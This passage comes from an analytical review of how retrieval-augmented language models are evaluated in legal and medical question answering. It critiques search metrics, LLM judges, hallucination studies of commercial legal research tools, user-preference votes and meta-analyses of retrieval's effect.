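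Developers often assess retrieval by scoring the search alone, because this takes less work than grading answers. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tested whether two common search scores predict good legal answers. They used 1,039 questions that citizens sent to South Korea's finance ministry and the officials' replies. Recall@200 is the share of the provisions cited in the official reply that appear in the first 200 search results. NDCG@20 is higher when the cited provisions are near the top of the 20 passages that the model receives.

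For GPT-4o, higher NDCG@20 was associated with fewer incorrect answers in all six versions of the system. Higher Recall@200 showed no such benefit, and in a few cases it was associated with worse answers. Kim and Lee call this a paradox and conclude that retrieving more can make legal answers worse.

I think a simpler explanation is more likely. 

The model saw only the top 20 passages. If two questions have equally good top-20 lists, the one with the higher Recall@200 has more relevant provisions in places 21 to 200, where the model could not use them. The statistical evidence is also weak, since only four of 36 tests of Recall@200 were significant and chance would produce about two. For more than half the questions, none of the cited provisions appeared in the first 200 results.

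The same study shows how much a reported error rate can depend on the way a judge is used. GPT-4o compared each answer with the official reply twice, with the order of the two texts reversed the second time. If the verdicts differed, the answer counted as inconclusive. These are the results without retrieval and the averages of the six versions with it:

| | GPT-4o | EXAONE 3.5 (a Korean model) |
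|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.4% → 13.2% | 9.5% → 12.6% |
| Incorrect | 48.5% → 42.4% | 58.6% → 26.4% |
| Inconclusive | 41.1% → 44.4% | 31.9% → 61.0% |
| Same conclusion as the official reply | 26.8% → 29.9% | 20.6% → 16.5% |

Kim and Lee describe the fall in incorrect answers as dramatic, but 29 points of EXAONE's 32-point fall went to the inconclusive group. EXAONE also reached the official conclusion less often with retrieval than without it. Retrieval made its answers harder to classify, and there is little sign that it made many of them right.

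Giving an LLM judge the relevant law can completely change its assessment of retrieval. For *Retrieval-based Evaluation for LLMs*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 100 questions about divorce from clients of a Korean law firm. Lawyers graded three answers to each question: one from a lawyer, one from ChatGPT and one from ChatGPT with retrieved documents.

One client asked whether transferring property to a spouse in a divorce settlement triggers capital gains tax. Under Korean case law it does not. ChatGPT without documents said that it could, while the retrieval version said that it did not:

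| | Answer without retrieval | Answer with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with the relevant ruling | 6 | 9 |

When the judge grading the answers did not have the ruling, it praised the wrong answer as detailed and accurate and wrote that the retrieval answer seemed to misunderstand the law. A study that relied on this judge would have reported that retrieval made the answers worse, although the lawyer saw a large improvement.

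Even the better verdict missed an apparent error in the retrieval answer. In the English translation, the answer reaches the right conclusion, but first calls the settlement a transfer "for valuable consideration", the opposite of what the ruling held. Unless this is a translation error, a claim-by-claim check would have marked that statement as false.

Across all the questions, giving the judge the ruling or statute improved its grading only moderately. The correlation between GPT-4's grades and the lawyers' rose from 0.50 to 0.59 with one judging method and from 0.45 to 0.51 with another. GPT-3.5's correlation stayed close to zero either way. Newer judges are much better, but they still make mistakes in a consistent direction. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers and erred mostly by being too strict.

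### Scores that can't rank good answers

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people expect of a metric. One is validity, which means scoring a real answer higher than an answer to some other question. The other is discriminative power, the ability to separate better systems from worse ones. The researchers had five small open models answer 11,528 questions from the online forum Reddit and compared the answers with people's replies. As a baseline, they also scored each reply against a model's answer to a different question.

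They measured both properties with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large.

| | Real answers against mismatched ones | Largest gap between two models | The same gap after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | about 2 | under 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

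Krishnappa and colleagues found that cosine similarity clearly separated real answers from mismatched ones but could not distinguish between the five models. Each model averaged about 29%, compared with 5% for mismatched answers. BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from shortest to longest answers (Qwen averaged 12 words and Llama 33), and the differences nearly vanished after an adjustment for length. MoverScore, which is also based on embeddings, showed a smaller gap between models, but most of it remained after the adjustment (0.37 before and 0.34 after).

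Studies of retrieval need metrics that can tell relevant answers apart. Answers produced with and without retrieved documents both address the question, so a score that only measures relevance will be about the same for each. Retrieval can also cut answers to nearly half their length, as it did with the cancer guideline, so a change in BERTScore precision may reflect length alone.

It is uncertain how far this applies to specialised fields, because the questions asked for opinions and no model used retrieval. Krishnappa and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to factual questions. The models may also have been about equally good, since three LLM judges could barely tell them apart either.

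### When overlap and facts rise together

Overlap scores sometimes rise with accuracy. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary retrieval with a method that first has the model draft the provisions it expects to find, then uses these drafts as search queries. On 226 questions about Korean statutes, the second method raised GPT-4o's word overlap with the gold answers by 19.4 points and its legal accuracy score by 30.8 points.

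The short gold answers help explain why overlap worked here. They average 30 words, and a typical one names the offence, the article and the maximum sentence. Citing the wrong article changes a noticeable part of such an answer, whereas a wrong voltage changes very little of an 848-token project description.

Overlap scores can also fall when an answer has no errors. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one and tested it on 50 legal questions. Five were so vague that the two models retrieved different statutes. Both answers could be legally reasonable, but the difference lowered the ROUGE-L score. Leaving out these five questions raised the mean score by about 0.03, so they averaged roughly 0.3 lower than the other 45.

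The broadest evidence in favour of overlap scores comes from KnowMT-Bench, the set of 801 questions on medicine, finance and law. Chen and colleagues report that factual F1, which combines precision and completeness, correlates positively with ROUGE-L and BLEU across 13 models. But earlier research cited in *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, had found only weak correlations.

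The correlation in KnowMT-Bench is not strong either. In the published averages for questions asked on their own, factual F1 has a correlation of about 0.32 with ROUGE-L and 0.51 with BLEU. With only 13 models, neither is significantly different from zero. Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on ROUGE-L, 21.2 to 18.7, but its factual F1 was 18.4, against Gemini's 28.2.

Chen and colleagues noticed that overlap scores undervalue models trained to reason at length, and suspect that subtle differences in style are the cause. Length seems at least as likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ROUGE-L of any model but an average factual F1, and it used 674 tokens per correct fact, compared with 226 for GPT-4o.

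A metric that correlates positively with accuracy across models can still fail to detect a particular change in an answer. A model that knows more about a field tends to pick the right topics and use the usual terms, so its overlap with the gold answer rises along with its accuracy. Replacing "5 mg" with "50 mg" leaves the topics and terms the same, so the overlap score may barely change.

In the KnowMT-Bench figures, a model with a factual F1 10 points higher has a ROUGE-L about 3.5 points higher on average, but individual models typically lie about 3.3 points above or below this trend, for reasons such as length and style. A change that affects both style and facts can therefore raise or lower ROUGE-L. In Oestreich and colleagues' experiment, for example, fine-tuning brought the wording closer to the gold descriptions and ROUGE-1 rose, even though the facts got much worse.

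In KnowMT-Bench, Chen and colleagues also asked each model the same questions again at the end of a conversation, which allows a comparison within each model. Factual F1 and ROUGE-L usually fell together. DeepSeek-V3, for example, lost about 20% on both. But ROUGE-L did not reflect the rise in false claims. The hallucination score, which counts contradictions of the gold answer, rose most for Gemini 2.5 Pro (42%) and QwQ-32B (41%), the two models whose ROUGE-L fell least (1.1% and 2.6%). The hallucination scores started at only about 3 out of 100, so even a large relative increase involved few claims.

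Chen and colleagues also tested retrieval, using Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieval doubled factual F1 from 19.9 to 40.8, nearly halved the hallucination score from 3.5 to 1.9, and cut the number of tokens per correct fact from 367 to 194. Their comparison with ROUGE and BLEU covers only answers written without retrieval. An overlap score would probably have risen with retrieval, because the answers contained more of the right facts and fewer words around them, but it could not have shown how much each change contributed.

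## Commercial research tools and trials with users in law and medicine

Researchers built most of the systems described so far and could switch retrieval on and off. Lawyers and doctors more often use commercial products that don't allow this. Tests of these products show how often they make mistakes, but can't isolate what retrieval adds. Trials with users show how retrieval affects their work, and votes show which answers they prefer.

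### Hallucinations in legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for Lexis+ AI, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations there "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested both companies' products in spring 2024 with 202 legal queries, which they registered in advance so they could not select ones that made the products look bad.

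Eighty queries were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

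Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand, first for whether they were correct and then for whether their sources supported them. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" is accurate if the answer cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that recognised the right. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is correct but "misgrounded", and if it cites nothing, it is "ungrounded".

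An answer counts as a hallucination if it is misgrounded or contains any false statement. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. This standard is stricter than faithfulness to the retrieved text, because an answer that accurately repeats a case from the wrong jurisdiction still counts as misgrounded. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a real citation has little value unless the source has authority in the relevant jurisdiction at the relevant time.

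| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | about half |

GPT-4, which answered without retrieved documents, hallucinated in 43% of its answers. Lexis+ AI did clearly better, but the 10-point gap between GPT-4 and Westlaw is only just larger than chance would explain with 202 queries.

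The last column, calculated from the other three, excludes incomplete answers and makes the two Thomson Reuters products look much worse. Magesh and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that when these two products gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. At least part of their advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions.

Length also matters, as it did with the cancer guideline. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If errors were spread evenly over the words, cutting Westlaw's answers to 219 words would lower the share containing a hallucination from 33% to about 22%. Length could then explain roughly two-thirds of the gap in hallucination rates between the two products.

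The fall from 43% to 17% or 33% doesn't measure the effect of retrieval, because none of these comparisons is paired. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but it also processes queries and answers in ways the company doesn't disclose. Magesh and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates probably overstate how often lawyers meet these errors in routine work.

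### Where the errors came from

The products list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out what had gone wrong. An answer could have several causes. Multiplying each cause's share of the hallucinated answers by the overall hallucination rate shows how common the cause was across all queries:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI: share of hallucinations | Westlaw: share of hallucinations | Lexis+ AI: share of all queries | Westlaw: share of all queries |
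|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 5% | 20% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Problems with the sources were about equally common in the two products. Almost all of the difference came from reasoning errors, which were four times as common in Westlaw. In the gain formula, the two searches seem to have had a similar *s*, but Westlaw's model had a lower *a*.

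One of Westlaw's reasoning errors was the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created in the online game Second Life. The cited passage only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

Lexis+ AI made a typical search error when it based its answer about the "moral wrong doctrine" on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. It also presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The case it cited was still valid but described the older decision. This error is similar to the outdated "30 days" policy but harder to catch, because a lawyer who checks only whether the cited case is still good law will miss it.

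Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and hides those flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard removes the link that would have shown users the error.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same fault in everyday use. In the defender's example, a user asks an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support that answer.

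### What later tests found

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results because they appear to concern older versions. The post also discusses an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, though one brief is not enough to establish how common such errors are.

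Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with practising lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing where they came from. The legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT on "authoritativeness", which covers the relevance and validity of the cited sources.

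All four products used retrieval, since ChatGPT had web search. This is therefore closer to a comparison of legal databases with the open web, although the underlying models may differ too. The legal databases seem to have improved the citations without making the answers more accurate. ChatGPT did better on authoritativeness when a question needed the latest information, probably because the legal tools often search only their own databases.

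Vals AI's overall score weights accuracy at 50%, sources at 40%, and clarity and suitability for sharing together at 10%. The AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. Clarity has so little weight that the overall score can't show whether the answers became harder to read.

Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group.

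*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tests different tools from Lexis and Westlaw, which compare the laws of all 50 US states. Its 1,647 yes-or-no questions are about unemployment insurance, for example whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The gold answers come from a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
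|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" to everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best standard retrieval system in an earlier study | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| STARA, after correcting the gold answers | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Precision here is the share of the tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that it found. Westlaw found most of the laws but was no more precise than a system that always answers "yes". Lexis+ AI was more precise but missed about seven laws in ten. A lawyer would have to check nearly everything with either tool, to remove false entries from Westlaw's results or find the laws Lexis+ AI missed.

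STARA, the best system, is a research tool that some of the paper's authors helped develop. It splits statutes along their own structure and adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model assesses it. Afane and colleagues rechecked all 181 of its apparent false positives and found that 135 were real laws the Department's attorneys had missed. Errors in a reference answer that took experts months to compile can therefore change a score by 9 points.

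This recheck covered the commercial tools on only three types of question. It found that 5 of 47 apparent false positives for Westlaw and 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI were correct. If those rates held across all question types, Westlaw's precision would rise to about 0.55 and Lexis+ AI's to about 0.80. The uneven rechecking therefore exaggerates STARA's lead in precision over Lexis+ AI, but it does not explain STARA's lead over Westlaw.

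The way Afane and colleagues asked their questions also affected the results. Westlaw accepts only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the context. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

To estimate factual precision, someone has to count claims. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, did this for eight systems built for research, with 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. A claim counted as a hallucination if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. These are the results for GPT-5 with two search methods:

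| | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, keyword search | 1.5% | 20% |
| GDPR, embedding search | 5.6% | 36% |
| Civil code, keyword search | 1.2% | 8% |
| Civil code, embedding search | 4.9% | 22% |

With keyword search, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR averaged 18 claims. Only 1.5% of claims were hallucinated, but 20% of answers contained at least one. The hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues reported for whole answers may therefore also be compatible with high factual precision, although a lawyer still has to find the false claim.

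Switching from keyword to embedding search roughly quadrupled GPT-5's rate of hallucinated claims on both sets. But Llama 3.1 8B did better on the civil code with embeddings, so keyword search is not always the better choice. Das and colleagues did not test the models without retrieval, so we can't tell from these rates how many errors retrieval prevented.

They also found high hallucination rates on questions with a false premise, but the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on these. The commercial products may have better safeguards against false premises, or the premises they were tested on may have been easier to recognise as false, as in the question about stolen sunlight.

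### A randomised trial with law students

Lawyers may correct a tool's mistakes, or trust the tool and miss them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that examined law students' finished work. The six tasks resembled a junior lawyer's work: an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a persuasive letter. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, a legal retrieval tool, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two without AI.

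Sources differ on the number of participants. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, gives 127, as do news reports on the March 2025 working paper. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 and cites the 2026 journal version. Clio sells Vincent but has no obvious reason to change this number. The productivity gains in the journal version also differ from those in the working paper, so Schwarcz and colleagues may have revised the sample or the analysis. The results by criterion below are from the working paper, as described in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

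| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8–15% higher on four tasks | 10–28% higher on four tasks |
| Clarity, organisation and professionalism | Higher on several tasks | Higher on several tasks |
| Legal analysis | No clear gain reported | Higher on three tasks |
| Accuracy | No clear gain, and lower on one task | Higher on one task |
| Hallucinations (4 without AI) | 3 | 11 |

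The retrieval tool made the students' work clearer and better organised but left its accuracy mostly unchanged. The reasoning model produced the largest gains in quality and also the most hallucinations. Its only gain in accuracy was on the complaint analysis, where the students already had the document they needed.

The hallucination counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The 127 students produced about 254 pieces of work in each condition, with only 3, 4 and 11 hallucinations. If hallucinations occurred independently and were equally likely in both conditions being compared, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The difference between 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

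The trial also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because nobody used Vincent with its search switched off. Vincent and o1-preview differ in other ways, including the ready-made prompts Vincent supplies. Schwarcz and colleagues found that students with Vincent wrote better than students without AI, but a plain language model might have improved clarity just as much.

In a questionnaire after the experiment, the students rated Vincent as more helpful for quality and o1-preview as more helpful for speed, but the graders had found larger gains in quality with o1-preview.

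### Eight clinical tools and twelve questions

*Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt and Scite. Krump and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 12 questions about treatments, causes and prognosis, and to list the medical concepts in all eight tools' answers to each question. They then sorted the concepts into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". Information scientists advised at each step.

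The tools did not differ significantly in how many must-have (p = 0.95) or nice-to-have (p = 0.16) concepts they covered, and none consistently covered them all. With only 12 questions, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

All eight tools use retrieval, so the study can't show whether retrieval helped. ChatGPT or another model without retrieved documents might have covered the same concepts, or only half of them. Testing even one such model on the same 12 questions would have made the comparison much more useful.

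The score also measures coverage, not accuracy, so a tool that names the right drug with the wrong dose could still get credit for mentioning the drug. The list of concepts comes from the tools' own answers, so if all eight searched much the same literature and missed the same recent trial, the omission wouldn't count against any of them.

Krump and colleagues tested the tools without doctors using them, and the pharmacists in Ong and colleagues' prescribing study used a model without retrieval. Neither study can therefore show what retrieved documents add to a professional's work.

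### What users vote for

Many developers judge general quality by asking users which of two answers they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 such votes on language models with web search. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for one. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups, and the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or explanations.

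To find out what wins votes, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise votes into a strength for each language model. They added differences between the answers, such as length, to the formula:

*P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + β·d)))*

Here *s_A* and *s_B* are the strengths of the two models, *d* is the difference in one feature on a standardised scale, and *β* measures how strongly votes go with that feature. If two models are equally strong and A's answer has one unit more of the feature, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*β*)):

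| Feature | *β* | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims whose citation supports them | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims whose citation is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Claims contradicted by their own citations had no significant effect on winning. A legal tool's answer that cites a real but unrelated case could therefore do well in such a vote, although Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

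Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with more citations may also cover more material, and users may be voting for that. The study used a language model to decide which citations were relevant, in a sample of about 800 conversations. Still, many users probably see the links without opening them. This is a serious problem for comparing answers with and without retrieval, because retrieval adds citations whether or not it corrects any errors.

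Miroyan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer than most to testing whether general quality stays the same with web search. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro twice in a general chat arena, once with web search and once without, and hid the search version's inline citations. In 544 comparisons, users preferred the search version 143 times and the plain version 156 times, and 245 comparisons were ties.

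The net preference was 2.4 percentage points against search, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points against it to 4 points in favour. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the two versions performed comparably, but they set no equivalence margin in advance. A test would have shown equivalence with a margin of 10 points but not with one of 5.

Although the overall vote was a tie, preferences differed by type of question. Users preferred the search version for factual lookups (p = 0.012). For text processing, such as editing a passage, they leaned towards the plain version (p = 0.077), which often gave more structured answers with headings and lists. The published p-values appear to be one-sided, because only a one-sided test on the overall vote counts reproduces the paper's figure. The two-sided values would be 0.024 for factual lookups, which is still significant, and 0.154 for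 text processing, which could easily be due to chance.

In the search arena, the plain version lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. That comparison is less informative because the opponents were different models. Both arenas also used general questions, and nobody checked whether the preferred answers were true. A similar vote on legal or medical questions, with the citations hidden and an expert checking each claim, would measure factual precision and general quality on the same answers.

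## What systematic reviews and pooled estimates show

Individual studies of retrieval have found effects ranging from large gains to small losses, so averaging them could be useful. A systematic review looks for all the studies that meet fixed criteria, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The most relevant estimate comes from a 2025 meta-analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA). Its underlying review selected 20 biomedical studies that compared language models with and without retrieval. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

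### Reading an odds ratio of 1.35

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A base model that gets 60% of questions right has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 1.35 gives 2.025, which converts back to 2.025/3.025, or about 67% correct. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 64% and 70%. Readers can easily mistake 1.35 for a 35% increase in correct answers, which would give 81%.

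The same odds ratio gives a different gain in percentage points depending on the base model's starting score. An odds ratio that raises a weak model from 30% to 37% would raise a strong one only from 90% to 92%.

These conversions assume that every study measured the share of correct answers, but the pooled studies seem to have measured quite different things. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One, by Zakka and colleagues, used 130 clinical cases and found answers with retrieval more accurate, complete, factual and safe. The other, on ear, nose and throat medicine, reported consistent answers and fewer hallucinations. Statisticians can convert each result into an odds ratio, but the average of those ratios doesn't measure any single outcome.

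A standard way to convert an odds ratio to a difference in standard deviations is to divide its logarithm by 1.81. An odds ratio of 1.35 therefore corresponds to 0.17 standard deviations. If grades from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of one point, that is a rise of 0.17 points, much less than the 0.64 points that Vollmer and colleagues found with the cancer guideline.

The estimate is therefore of little use for judging factual precision. It doesn't measure the share of true claims in an answer, and if it includes grades for completeness or safety, it mixes factual accuracy with general quality. It is still reasonable evidence that retrieval usually improved whatever the researchers chose to measure.

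The fairly narrow interval doesn't mean that retrieval helps reliably, either. It describes the uncertainty about the average, and the effect in a single study can lie far outside it. Some results from earlier sections, converted to odds ratios, show how far:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues, five models: answers with no hallucination | 58% | 96% | about 17 |
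| Tarabanis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: cardiology questions | 24.9% | 57.5% | 4.08 |
| Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3.5: average of five question sets | 60.7% | 71.6% | 1.63 |
| Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4: average of five question sets | 73.4% | 80.0% | 1.45 |
| Tarabanis and colleagues, DeepSeek R1: cardiology questions | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.12 |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o: answers with no false statement | 68.0% | 62.0% | 0.77 |

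Only the first and last rows depend on finding false statements, and they are the two extremes, so an average of 1.35 does not represent either one.

### Rare diseases and larger models

A second meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, found a bigger difference but is even harder to interpret. It pooled how often a system's first diagnosis was correct. Eight results from augmented systems averaged 52.5% (95% interval 42.0 to 62.9), and eleven from plain language models averaged 35.4% (30.6 to 40.4), an odds ratio of about 2.

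"Augmented" covers retrieval, multi-step agents and fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from retrieved documents. The two groups also come largely from different papers, with different models and patients. The four papers that tested both kinds of system on the same cases are better evidence. The augmented system scored higher in all four, by 4.5 to 36 points.

One result relevant to choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning comes from MINT, a fine-tuned system that got 47.6% of diagnoses right for diseases in its training data but only 7.0% for other diseases. A baseline with retrieval got 13.8% right on those other diseases, nearly twice MINT's score but still poor.

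The JAMIA estimate is also about older models. Amugongo and colleagues reviewed 70 health care studies, going up to February 2025, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the models used most often. Newer models may gain less, and *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* appears to support this. It tested six very large models, including GPT-5 and o3, which scored 76–86% on radiology questions without documents. Neither ordinary web retrieval nor a multi-step version improved their scores significantly, and the paper concludes that such models can handle these questions without retrieval.

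That conclusion is too strong for the data. With multi-step retrieval, GPT-5 rose from 82% to 88% and DeepSeek-V3 from 76% to 86%, which are odds ratios of about 1.6 and 1.9, both above the pooled 1.35. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%. An odds ratio of 1.35 would raise a score of 82% only to 86%, and the confidence intervals for single scores were up to 17 points wide, so a test of this size could easily miss such an effect. Ordinary retrieval made almost no difference, so these models may benefit only from a better search, but the test is too small to settle that either.

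### What 157 health care studies measured

A 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) asked how researchers evaluate retrieval, and did not try to estimate its effect. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers 157 health care studies that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026:

| What the studies reported | Studies |
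|---|---|
| A separate evaluation of the search | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| A check of answers against the retrieved evidence (grounding or faithfulness) | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
| Such a check for single claims, sentences or citations | 22 of 157 (14.0%) |
| A test of how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (5.7%) |
| Offline tests only | 140 of 157 (89.2%) |
| Agreement between raters, where people graded answers | 26 of 94 (27.7%) |
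| Controls for bias, where an LLM judge graded answers | 15 of 41 (36.6%) |

Seven in ten studies did not evaluate the search. If one of them finds no gain, the search may have returned nothing useful (low *s* in the gain formula), or the model may have misused good passages (low *a*). These problems have different remedies. Only 32 of the 157 studies reported a recall score for the search, which is the closest measure of *s* available from most papers.

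Gains are ambiguous too, because researchers may credit retrieval with an improvement that came from the prompt, the answer format or the grading method, as the JMIR review warns. For example, part of Llama's gain on the cardiology questions came from no longer favouring option A. A paired comparison with the same instructions removes some of this doubt. But the review did not require studies to include a version without retrieval, so some of the 157 may be unable to measure its effect.

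Nearly three-quarters of the studies never checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers. In these studies, an unchanged ROUGE-L score or overall grade doesn't show whether factual accuracy also stayed the same, unless the study checked accuracy in some other way.

The 14% is the share of studies that checked answers against retrieved evidence, which is not quite the share that measured factual precision. It would leave out studies in which experts judged each statement true or false from their own knowledge, and it would include a study that confirmed every claim against an outdated leaflet. The share that measured precision could therefore be higher or lower, though it would have to be several times higher to include most studies.

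Gaps in the reporting of grading matter most for small differences. Of the 94 studies with human graders, 68 did not report how far the graders agreed, so readers can't judge whether a rise of 0.1 or 0.2 in clarity is more than noise. Of the 41 studies with an LLM judge, 26 reported no control for bias, such as repeating a comparison with the two answers in reverse order. Some researchers may have made these checks without reporting them.

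Offline tests use stored questions or cases and do not involve anyone's actual work. Only 17 studies went beyond offline tests, including two prospective clinical studies and three of systems in real use. The pooled medical evidence is therefore almost entirely about the answers themselves, with little on whether doctors who read them make fewer mistakes.

### How studies get into a review

Most of this literature comes from people who tested retrieval systems they had built. Amugongo and colleagues included only papers that proposed a retrieval method, so their review could have excluded studies that tested whether retrieval helps without proposing a method.

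Brown and colleagues, whose review covers all fields, included only papers with at least 30 citations, or 15 for papers from 2025. After they removed duplicates and papers outside their date range, 3,069 records remained, and the citation rule eliminated 2,867 (93%). They wanted influential work, which is sensible for a history of methods, but selecting papers by citations is a poor way to estimate an average effect if papers that report a large improvement are cited more.

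Journals and authors can have a similar effect by leaving disappointing results unpublished. Suppose many studies each test a base model on 100 questions and the same model with retrieval on another 100, and the true scores are 60% and 63%. A single study would need to observe a gain of about 14 points to reach statistical significance. If only significant gains were published, the average published gain would be more than four times the true gain of 3 points. Nobody can know how strong this effect is for retrieval without a record of the unpublished studies, but an odds ratio of 1.35 is small enough for a moderate bias to matter.

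The medical reviews draw on much the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, selected 67 studies from 917 articles in a search up to May 2025. Amugongo and colleagues selected 70 studies from 2,139 articles over a largely overlapping period.

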